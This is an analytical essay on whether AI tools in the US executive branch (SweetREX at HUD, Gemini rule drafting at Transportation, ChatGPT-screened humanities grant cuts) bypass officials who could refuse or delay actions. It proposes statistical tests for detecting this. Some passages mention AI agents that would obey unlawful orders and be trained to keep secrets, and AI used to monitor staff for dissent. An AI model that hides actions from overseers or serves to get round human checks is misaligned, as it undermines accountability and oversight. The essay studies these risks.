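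Trump suffered frequent defeats in his first term but signed far more orders in his second. That is some evidence against strong deterrence, but it doesn't show how many other plans his lawyers persuaded him to drop.

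## Which steps of executive action AI can shorten

If AI lets a government finish its actions sooner, more of them will be complete before a court can rule. Whether AI also weakens officials who might object depends on whose work it takes over. A program that drafts a regulation may replace a lawyer who would have warned that the regulation was illegal or deliberately delayed it, while a program that sorts letters replaces clerks who could not have stopped a policy anyway.

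### Why a president's staff can limit him

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limit on presidents has always been practical. One person cannot follow what nearly 3 million employees in about 400 agencies are doing, so officials can delay an instruction, misread it or never learn what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make this ungovernable bureaucracy governable.

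Part of the change would come from monitoring. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign, and DOGE used an AI model to sort the replies, according to Rozenshtein. It later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. The same technology could search emails and memos for dissent.

A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could also check every draft against his likely views. It could produce an opinion for him on subjects he has never considered, such as labels for organic food. An official who now settles such questions herself would have to follow the model or openly depart from it.

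DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a larger gain from information that moves up to the president. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and advises on major decisions. Officials might keep their discretion but lose the influence they have from choosing what the president hears.

Both accounts are mostly predictions. DOGE's emails are evidence that a government can use AI to watch its staff, but not that staff have stopped resisting. Nine months into the administration, the acting head of OIRA was still complaining that agencies were too slow to repeal rules.

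Rozenshtein's argument helps to separate faster work from bypass. If the people who used to do a task could not refuse or delay the action, AI only speeds up the work. If they could, and nobody with similar knowledge, time and job security still has a chance to object, the change is a bypass, even if the same officials still sign the papers.

| Stage | What AI can do | Whose work it replaces | Could they refuse or delay? | When it becomes a bypass |
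|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Research the law and write the text | Agency lawyers and policy staff | Informally, by objecting or stalling | Nobody who might object studies the draft |
| Clearance and central review | Check a draft against law and policy | Senior lawyers, agency heads and OIRA | Yes | The software's approval replaces theirs |
| Public comments | Sort and summarize them | Contractors and rule writers | Contractors could not, but rule writers could pass on objections | Serious objections never reach whoever decides |
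| Individual decisions | Select grants, contracts or people | Specialist staff | Often | Officials approve a list without examining the cases |

### Drafting regulations

The US Transportation Department has the most ambitious known plan for drafting regulations with AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department wanted to go from an idea for a regulation to a complete draft, ready for OIRA to review, in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that producing a draft with Google's Gemini model should take no more than 20 minutes.

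In the invented 400-day timetable used earlier, drafting and internal clearance took 180 days. Cutting them to 30 would still leave a total of 250 days, because central review, consultation and delivery would take as long as before. People's work would take up most of the 30 days, since Gemini would finish its part on the first morning.

The plan has produced little that anyone outside the department can measure. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled that the sample it produced resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal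 effort, and one called it marketing.

The rule writers whose work Gemini would do have no formal veto. But some have decades of experience, and they are often the first to notice that a rule conflicts with a statute or would make a pipeline less safe. After the demonstration, one employee thought their job would be to proofread Gemini's drafts. If rule writers still have time to challenge the substance, the plan just speeds up their work. But Zerzan's remark that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and was "flooding the zone" suggests that they might not. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

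In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to draft and revise laws with AI and set up an office to do it. Its prime minister predicted that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. The country's federal assembly only advises on legislation, so faster drafting would not take a veto away from elected representatives.

### The deregulation tool at HUD

DOGE designed SweetREX, a tool that covers almost the whole process of repealing a rule, and presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development in the summer of 2025. It compares each section of a regulation with the law it is based on and recommends whether to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Staff record their responses in a spreadsheet. The software then drafts the repeal, groups public comments by argument and writes the final rule for lawyers to edit.

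HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) reproduces the slides in which DOGE estimated how much of lawyers' time this would save.

| Task | Hours per section without AI | Hours per section with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

Adding policy analysts' time brings the totals to 36 hours without AI and 2.4 hours with it, according to Silver's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*. Silver, who wrote rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, finds the 36-hour figure hard to believe. Seven lawyers and economists there worked nearly full-time for over a year on a rule about loan officers' pay. The bureau is now considering rescinding part of that rule. Silver says a much smaller team could write the repeal, but he doubts it would need only 36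 hours.

DOGE allowed especially little time for comments. For the repeal of a single section, it gave lawyers ten hours to deal with more than 100,000 comments, or about a third of a second each. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). If DOGE underestimated the work people do now, it may also have underestimated how much would be left for them after the software had finished.

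DOGE claimed that HUD had used the tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. Staff could decide to keep a section, and deciding to delete one does not repeal it, but The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* treated the decisions as deletions. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the documents do not make clear whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's output. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool.

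The government-wide goal was to eliminate half of some 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026, the GW Regulatory Studies Center reports. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, agencies were to finish their own lists of regulations to eliminate by 1 September 2025, and DOGE would then combine them into one "delete list".

The closest thing to a result is the administration's own tally for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It lists 646 deregulatory actions, 218 of which changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. American Action Forum's *The Deregulation Scorecard* (2026) notes that the larger figure is hard to check because it includes items that never appeared in the Federal Register. One action can remove many rules, and the tally ends before DOGE's deadline, but the 218 actions would have had to remove an average of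 about 460 rules each to reach 100,000. The tally doesn't show how many of the actions involved AI.

### Clearance and central review

SweetREX still lets lawyers and policy staff object to a repeal, but it makes objecting harder. The guide for HUD's staff describes deletion as "the default case", although the existing rule is still the legal status quo. Staff are asked for three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the tool has marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section that the tool would keep.

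Whether staff could give each section serious attention depends on how many of them shared the work. Making 1,083 decisions in two weeks, or ten working days, meant about 108 a day. Ten reviewers would have had around 45 minutes for each section, and three would have had around 13. At least one reviewer read carefully enough to find several errors. The employee said, in remarks that The Daily Beast repeated, that the tool had wrongly concluded in a couple of places that a regulation went beyond its statute.

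HUD also had fewer people able to catch such mistakes. By June 2025, its legal office had lost 39 percent of its staff, including many managing attorneys, according to Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). These losses came from job cuts, not software. An agency that loses so many lawyers normally has to do less, which gives the remaining lawyers some bargaining power. If AI lets the agency issue just as many rules with fewer lawyers, their objections carry less weight.

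None of these cases shows AI replacing OIRA's reviewers, and the office's shorter deadlines do not depend on software.

A House bill introduced in January 2026 would have the White House budget office run an AI tool over the federal code every year to find redundant or outdated rules, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). The responsible agency would still decide what to do about each one. The bill would therefore speed up the review without leaving the decisions to AI, provided that agencies have enough staff to check the tool's findings and reject those they disagree with.

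### Sorting public comments

Agencies have used software for years to sort public comments on proposed rules. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the law professor Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and put the pieces into categories. The contractors had no say over the rule, so using a program to do the same sorting in minutes doesn't remove a veto.

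Using AI to interpret comments is riskier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Transportation Department uses one to detect commenters' sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Suppose 9,000 people send the same message in favour of a new braking standard, and one engineer explains that the brakes will fail in cold weather. A count of opinions would give her comment almost no weight, but a court could strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer it.

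Officials could also filter out objections on purpose. At the panel where Coglianese spoke, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that they might tell a tool to ignore any comment that mentions race, though he gave no example of an agency doing so. SweetREX does leave lawyers to choose which of the public's arguments belong in the final rule. Rule writers have always made such choices, but they used to make them after people had read the comments.

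Checking an AI tool's summaries of public comments can take as long as reading the comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests testing a tool on past consultations by comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis.

The UK government made a similar comparison in 2025 with Consult, a tool that groups responses by theme. It tested the tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and reported that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. It also projected that such tools could save officials about 75,000 days of work a year. Close agreement on common themes is weaker evidence that the tool would catch rare objections like the engineer's.

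### Decisions about grants, contracts and people

The clearest case of bypass is from April 2025, when the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE staff admitted in testimony that they had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They asked for each answer in fewer than 120 characters, Government Executive reports.

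The people who ran the agency's established grant review process could have objected that a project was worthwhile or protected by law. DOGE's staff acknowledged that they had not examined the applications, CBS News reported. The agency's chair signed the notices, so the formal record shows the usual official approving them. But a judge found that DOGE had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, according to SDNY Blog.

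A federal judge ruled in May 2026 that the grant terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement from ACLS, one of the groups that sued, calls the terminations the largest mass termination in the agency's history. The ruling came 13 months after the grants ended, too late to help any researcher who had already abandoned a project.

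ChatGPT made it easier for a few DOGE staff with no expertise in the humanities to sort a large number of grants without asking anyone who had it. It did not give DOGE its power over the grants, and the staff could have cancelled the same number by searching the descriptions for keywords.

A DOGE engineer built a similar program for contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It read roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. By June 2025 the department had cancelled about two dozen of them, and it said its employees had reviewed contracts before ending any. The small number of cancellations suggests that people were still making decisions, although some reviews may have been unfinished.

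AI could also remove the choice that officials now have to make about which individuals to pursue. Rozenshtein imagines an AI system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against all of them. Immigration officers can now leave a harmless case alone, and Congress may have set harsh penalties expecting them to do so. Enforcing the law in every case would make it much more severe without any change to its text.

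### Why AI may favour the executive

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that further advances in AI will strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts unless new policies prevent it. The executive has a single leader and many more tasks to automate, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree and often care more about their party than about Congress's powers. AI is also easier to control from the centre than a workforce, because a few people can run the data centres and models that do the work of thousands.

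They are most concerned about AI agents that could replace officials altogether. An official who receives an unlawful order has reasons to refuse it. The law protects her from punishment for refusing, a later administration might prosecute her for obeying, and she may think the order wrong. She can also tell a journalist. An AI agent would have none of these reasons unless its designers or the law supplied them, and its designers would probably train it to keep secrets.

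O'Keefe and his co-authors add that AI could let the government finish an action before courts can intervene. People would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to obtain from the federal government.

They concede that the most advanced AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works, perhaps because of the technology's limits or bureaucratic inertia. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of AI uses, for example, listed 82 items by April 2026, but many were routine tools for tasks such as scheduling and technical support. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) judged the agency's practical adoption "much more aspirational than real".

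### Checking by people and by courts

People still have to check what AI produces, and Ascher argues that their capacity to do so should set the pace. Suppose a lawyer can properly examine two draft rules a week, and AI increases the number she receives from two to ten. If she keeps her standards, eight drafts wait and the agency finishes no more rules than before. If she approves all ten, each gets a fifth of the attention, and her review may become a formality. AI could help her check some points, such as whether a draft fits a particular court ruling. Ascher thinks she would find it much harder to verify a model's conclusion that the draft fits every relevant precedent.

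Agency leaders who want speed can ignore this limit, so checking protects against bypass only if someone insists on it. Silver also doubts that AI can replace the negotiation among an agency's offices, its leaders and outside groups. Silver may be right about rules that need a compromise, but an administration that wants to repeal a rule outright has less need to negotiate.

Courts strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, an article about the Transportation Department, that AI drafts may be especially prone to these faults. An agency that saves five months on drafting has to start again if it then loses in court.

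Opponents of a rule may not know that AI wrote it. The law professor Bridget Dooling explains in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not disclose when they use AI in particular rules, and that AI-written text can pass undetected. A court can still reject a rule for a visible mistake, whoever or whatever made it. But if the text looks sound and the complaint is that no official really considered it, opponents would need evidence of what happened inside the agency, because courts generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly.

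Better models would weaken the protection that comes from AI mistakes. A repeal with no invented citations and a plausible answer to every comment would be harder to overturn, even if nobody at the agency had thought about whether it was a good idea.

### AI for opponents, courts and legislatures

People who check the executive can use AI too. Ascher advises campaigners to search the Transportation Department's new rules for errors in reasoning, which AI could help them do faster. Software already helps outsiders follow large numbers of rules. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) uses a platform that takes in Federal Register documents and splits each rule into the separate duties it imposes.

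If opponents and judges also worked faster, they would offset some of the executive's gain. In the earlier example, a court needed 30 days to stop an action that took 180, so the government had completed a sixth of it. If AI halves the action to 90 days and the court still needs 30, the government completes a third. If the court's time also halves, to 15 days, the government again completes a sixth.

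But courts probably can't speed up that much. Perhaps 10 of the 30 days go to research and writing, and the rest to the government's response, a hearing and the decision. Halving only the research and writing time would bring the order forward to day 25, when 28 percent of the action is complete. Unions sued over the leave for USAID staff within days and won an order the next day, so drafting was hardly the main obstacle in that case.

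O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft laws quickly when the executive misuses AI. This might help when members agree on a goal but are stuck on details. It would do little when the majority supports the president, or when he can veto whatever Congress passes.

The more promising suggestions concern the government's own systems. Designers might make these systems comply automatically with court orders or send regular reports to congressional committees. That could make it harder for an agency to ignore an order. But the executive would run the systems, so someone outside it would need to check that these features were still switched on.

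## Whether a sudden speed-up would show that AI is bypassing vetoes

Outsiders who cannot inspect a government's AI systems can still time its actions. If an agency that used to take a year to issue a rule began to take a month soon after it adopted AI, many people would suspect that the software had replaced staff who used to object. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The government's actions became faster.
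2. AI caused the change.
3. The time saved came from a stage at which someone could refuse.
4. That person can no longer refuse.

Any of these could be false even if those above it are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all four were true would be 41 percent.

### Testing the premises

A surge in the number of actions doesn't prove that any of them was faster. Suppose ten teams each take 100 days to prepare an order. If they start at ten-day intervals, the government issues one order every ten days. If they all start on the same day, it issues nothing for 100 days and then ten orders at once, even though each order took as long as before. Researchers therefore need to measure how long comparable actions took, as well as count them.

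Showing that AI caused a speed-up requires some idea of what would have happened without it. The nearest evidence from government is *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, a 2026 study of two Brazilian government units whose staff were trained to use free versions of commercial AI tools. Average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in one unit and from 34 to 17 in the other. The teams and the rules they worked under stayed the same, so neither dismissals nor new procedures explain the change. But a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as easier cases. People still supervised all the work, so the change looks like faster work rather than a bypass of vetoes.

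*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) has a stronger design. It followed software developers at one company who began using AI tools at different times. The number of code changes each developer submitted was flat in the months before adoption and rose only afterwards, by about 42 percent in the main estimate. Another method gave an effect roughly 40 percent smaller, but still statistically significant.

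Even if AI caused a speed-up, a lost veto may account for very little of the time saved. Suppose an agency issues a rule 120 days sooner, saving 110 days on drafting and ten by eliminating a check at which its lawyers could have vetoed the rule.

Reviewers' decisions are better evidence than their speed of whether they can still refuse. Suppose they used to take 60 days and rejected 10 of every 100 drafts, and with AI they take 20 days. If they still reject about 10, they are probably doing the same work faster. If they reject none, they may have lost the ability to refuse, but the drafts may also have improved, or agencies may have stopped submitting drafts they expect to be rejected. Court rulings can help distinguish these explanations, because better drafts should lead to fewer defeats in court, while reviewers who no longer catch mistakes should lead to more.

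### Rival explanations

Several things other than AI can speed up a government. The table gives what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | When the speed-up begins | Agencies affected | Stages shortened | Losses in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New government with a prepared agenda | When it takes office, then fades | Those central to its programme | Drafting, because aides wrote the texts earlier | Depend on how far the agenda stretches the law |
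| Emergency powers | When the emergency begins | Those responsible for the response | Consultation and waiting periods | Few if judges accept the emergency, more if they don't |
| Changed procedure | When the new instructions take effect | All those the instructions cover | The stages the instructions name | More, if the law required the old steps |
| Purged staff | Soon after the dismissals | Those that lost staff | Clearance, while drafting and delivery may slow down | More, because fewer people catch mistakes |
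| AI as faster work | As each agency adopts AI | Those that adopted it | Drafting, research and sorting | Unchanged or fewer |
| AI as bypass | As each agency adopts AI | Those that adopted it | Clearance and review by people who could refuse | More, unless the software catches the same mistakes |

The speed-up's start date and the agencies affected can help separate AI from the other explanations, but they can't show whether AI made the work faster or bypassed vetoes. That requires evidence about stages and court losses, and court evidence arrives slowly. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulations, takes an average of 12.7 months to resolve a case, according to Livingston.

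The explanations can also overlap. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* describes an administration that is cutting its workforce and turning to AI to do more with fewer people. If the agencies that lose the most staff also adopt the most AI, a purge and a bypass will begin in the same agencies at about the same time.

The pandemic shows how easily a speed-up could be mistaken for AI bypassing vetoes. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, a report by Congress's auditors, counts major rules that agencies issued without the usual proposal and comment period. Agencies issued between 3 and 10 of these a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020, 38 of them about COVID-19. The total fell to 24 in 2021 and 2 in 2022. According to Crews, OIRA's central review of economically significant rules also sped up, from an average of 77 days in 2019 to 57 in 2020.

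A sudden speed-up is not by itself a sign of AI, since rulemaking sped up during the COVID-19 pandemic before agencies had today's drafting tools. GAO notes that agencies cited good cause for 41 of the 55 COVID-19 rules they expedited between 2020 and 2023. The timing and subjects of the rules point clearly to the emergency as the cause. Some of these rules were a bypass in the sense used here, because agencies skipped a step that rules normally need, but AI had nothing to do with it.

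### The surge of 2025

In early 2025, President Trump issued about seven times as many executive orders as presidents from Kennedy to Biden averaged in their first 100 days. But regulations, which pass through more stages, did not speed up in the same way. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) counts 43 economically significant final rules in the administration's first year, compared with 70 in Biden's and 54 in Obama's. The total number of final rules was about 26 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024.

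Part of the fall is normal when the presidency changes hands. Crews explains that new presidents usually freeze their predecessors' unfinished rules, which reduces the Federal Register's page count. The administration also wanted fewer new rules. But repealing a rule usually requires another rule, so a large and rapid deregulation campaign should have produced more rules.

In Crews's figures, central review became faster only for the most important rules. Reviews of economically significant rules were on average 16 days shorter in 2025 than in 2017, Trump's first year in office. Reviews of other rules took an average of 89 days, the longest average since 2015. If AI had generally helped reviewers read faster, both averages should have fallen. A simpler explanation is that OIRA put the president's priorities first. The averages are imperfect, though, because they include drafts left over from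 the Biden administration. Agencies appear to have withdrawn 71 drafts in January 2025 alone, according to Ballotpedia.

The timing also fits a prepared agenda much better than it fits AI. New orders fell sharply during 2025, while agencies were using more AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024. Some of that growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not begun. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that AI had not transformed the executive branch by May 2026.

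Trump's defeats in court do little to show which explanation is right. A president who works through an ambitious agenda, declares emergencies or changes procedures can lose cases without using AI. All three happened in 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts 11 declared emergencies that year, including one on energy in which Trump told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up permits.

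This evidence doesn't rule out that AI was used to bypass people in 2025. The inventories omit DOGE's use of AI, and DOGE did bypass people when it used ChatGPT to select which humanities grants to end. But ending a grant doesn't add to a count of executive orders or regulations. The national surge and this bypass, the clearest case, happened in the same few months but had little to do with each other.

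Rulemaking may accelerate later. In July 2026 the administration listed 3,326 planned rulemaking actions, the most in a decade, and the Transportation Department had the most deregulatory ones, with 230, according to American Action Forum. The department plans to draft rules with AI, but that may not explain its high count. Transportation also led the previous list, published in September 2025, when it had 55 more such actions. Deregulation also picked up in the second year of Trump's first term, before agencies had tools of this kind.

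### How much a surge should change the odds

The value of a surge as evidence depends on how often surges happen without a bypass. Suppose that 10 percent of governments use AI to bypass people who could refuse, and that a surge occurs in 80 percent of these governments and 30 percent of the others. A second sign is that review disappears only in agencies that adopted AI, which happens in half of governments with a bypass and 5 percent of those without one. The table applies these invented figures to 2,000 governments, on the assumption that within each group the second sign is equally likely whether or not there is a surge.

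| Governments | With a bypass | Without a bypass | Share with a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| With a surge | 160 | 540 | 23% |
| With a surge and the second sign | 80 | 27 | 75% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. A surge multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and the second sign multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. The final odds are 80 to 27, or a probability of about 75 percent.

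A surge alone leaves bypass unlikely because many governments speed up for other reasons. The second sign is much more informative because those other reasons seldom produce it. It is less informative if something other than bypass tends to produce both signs. For example, purges might often cause surges, and the agencies that lose staff might also tend to adopt AI. The second sign might then appear in 20 percent of governments with a surge but no bypass, instead of 5 percent. That would raise the number of false cases from 27 to 108 and lower the probability of bypass from 75 to 43 percent.

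The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only 2 percent of governments had a bypass, seeing both signs together would raise the probability of one to 35 percent. Nobody has enough known cases to say whether 2 or 10 percent is closer to the truth.

Waiting for both signs would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

| When to raise an alarm | Alarms | False alarms | Cases missed, out of 200 |
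|---|---|---|---|
| After a surge | 700 | 540 | 40 |
| After a surge and the second sign | 107 | 27 | 120 |

The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If a legislative committee only asks an agency for its review records, a false alarm does little harm, and a surge may be reason enough. Accusing the government of having removed a check on its power should require the stronger evidence, and even then one accusation in four would be wrong in this example.

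### A test that researchers could run

US records contain much of what researchers would need to look for the second sign. The Federal Register gives the dates when rules are proposed, made final and take effect. For each draft under central review, OIRA publishes the agency, the stage, the date it arrived, any legal deadline and an identification number for matching it with other records. Court dockets show who sued, when, and how the judge ruled. Researchers would need internal records to find out when drafting began and how long an agency's own lawyers took.

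It is harder to tell when agencies adopted AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the rules for agencies' annual AI inventories. The inventory form has a field for the date when each AI use began operating or its pilot started. But agencies may report common uses collectively, and these include writing first drafts of documents, so the use that matters most for rulemaking may have no date. Some entries also lack identifiers that stay the same from year to year, so Brookings had to match uses between years by agency and name.

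Researchers could fill some gaps with agencies' own statements. Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’* reports that the Transportation Department's general counsel called it the "first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". That makes the department an obvious one to study. A comparison agency is harder to find because several others already use or test AI in rulemaking, according to Lee.

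*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change in a similar group that did not. The second group's change is an estimate of how much the first would have changed anyway. The comparison here should also account for staff cuts, so this invented example has four groups.

| Agencies | Days in legal clearance before | Days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
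| Adopted AI and cut staff | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Cut staff only | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| Adopted AI only | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Did neither | 60 | 55 | −5 |

Clearance time fell by 40 days in agencies that cut staff and adopted AI, and by 25 days in agencies that cut staff without adopting it. AI therefore accounts for 15 of the 40 days, although a before-and-after comparison of the first group would attribute all 40 to it. Among agencies that kept their staff, AI accounts for a reduction of 5 days. AI seems to shorten clearance most where the fewest people remain to object, which would be a good reason to look at what happened to their objections.

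This method assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without AI. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups' clearance times moved together before adoption, much as the company study checked that output was flat before developers started using AI. The assumption would still fail if agency leaders adopted AI just as they began pressing lawyers to approve drafts faster.

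*Change-point detection* looks for the date that best divides a series into periods with different averages, so researchers can use it without knowing the adoption date. Suppose average monthly review times are 70, 72, 68, 70, 40, 42, 38 and 40 days. For each possible split, the method adds up the squared differences between each month's review time and its period's average. The total is 16 for a split after the fourth month and 736 for a split after the third, so splitting after the fourth fits much better. Extra splits can always make the fit look better, so researchers usually add a penalty for each one.

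*The Case for Temporal Transparency* (2016) applied this approach to the number of stops New York police made each day under their stop-and-frisk programme. It found a sharp fall on 29 October 2012, from an average of 1,147 stops a day the week before to 193. The paper attributes this fall to a policy the police had announced, and it found three other changes that they had not announced. But the method can only find when something changed, not why, and Hurricane Sandy also reached New York on 29 October, which could explain at least the first few days of the fall.

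A test for breaks may also find a sudden change where there was only a gradual one. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied three methods to the topics of online discussions about AI in education. Two of them agreed on the most prominent dates of change, whatever number of breaks the researchers tried. The third found no break at any setting, because the topics had drifted gradually. The effect of AI adoption may also be gradual, since the company study found that it grew as developers gained experience. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) studied breaks in online discussion alongside 258 of Trump's executive orders, but it dated changes in what people posted about, not in how fast the government acted.

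No published study appears to have combined these methods to test whether AI removed a government's internal vetoes. One obstacle is the small number of important rules. Suppose researchers have 20 rules from before adoption and 20 from after it for each of two agencies, one that adopted AI and one for comparison. If review times have a standard deviation of 50 days, the estimated effect of AI would have to be at least about 44 days to be statistically significant by a conventional test. Including minor rules would give more data, but reviewers seldom have reason to refuse those.

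For this reason, researchers should also read the files for a smaller number of disputed rules. They could check who raised a serious objection, whether anyone with authority answered it and whether the draft changed. A few rules with ignored objections would be stronger evidence of lost veto power than a 15-day fall in the average time.

### What the test would miss

AI could bypass vetoes without speeding up decisions. If drafts wait in a queue for legal clearance, software could replace the lawyers who review them without shortening the wait. Officials may also keep their formal power to reject drafts but become afraid to use it. According to Public Citizen, DOGE reportedly used AI to monitor at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump. If monitoring makes a lawyer sign a draft she would once have rejected, the process may take as long as before.

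Secret actions may leave no public dates from which to measure their speed. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI system that detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation afterward, the president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news later that day. Nobody outside the government could compare that response with earlier ones. OMB's inventories exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems, so they would not show that the system existed.

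Even for ordinary rules, an agency may be unable to show what its software did. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, explains that the standard terms for buying commercial products make it hard for agencies to compel AI companies to disclose training data or audit logs. Researchers might establish that an agency used a model but not what part the model played in a decision.

Governments can also manipulate the measure once they know people are watching it. The White House could read a draft informally for 50 days, let the agency submit it officially and then approve it 28 days later. OIRA's record would show a 28-day review instead of a 78-day one. A government that wanted to avoid suspicion could instead hold finished drafts until a normal amount of time had passed.

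Analysts already dispute how the administration counts deregulation. Government Executive (2026) reports that OIRA claimed 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the first eight months, but that analysts at the GW Regulatory Studies Center concluded it had "gamed its methodology". American Action Forum found a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 from the start of the fiscal year in October 2025 to July. The two ratios cover different periods and also use different counting rules. The forum counts published rules with measurable economic effects, while the administration seems to include less formal steps, such as no longer making airline passengers take off their shoes at security.

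Finally, warnings may come too late. Agencies were supposed to publish their 2025 AI inventories by 2 December, but the original deadline for sending them to OMB fell during a government shutdown, FedScoop reports. OMB moved the publication date to 28 January 2026. An AI tool that an agency started using in January 2025 could therefore have been in use for a year before it appeared in a published inventory. The government's list of planned rules, which normally comes out twice a year, did not come out between September 2025 and July 2026.

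Staff can give a much earlier warning than a sudden speed-up can. Employees told ProPublica about the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with AI before the department was known to have published any such rule. If AI takes over the work of these employees, the government may lose people who could object to what it does and who are the most likely to report it to the public.
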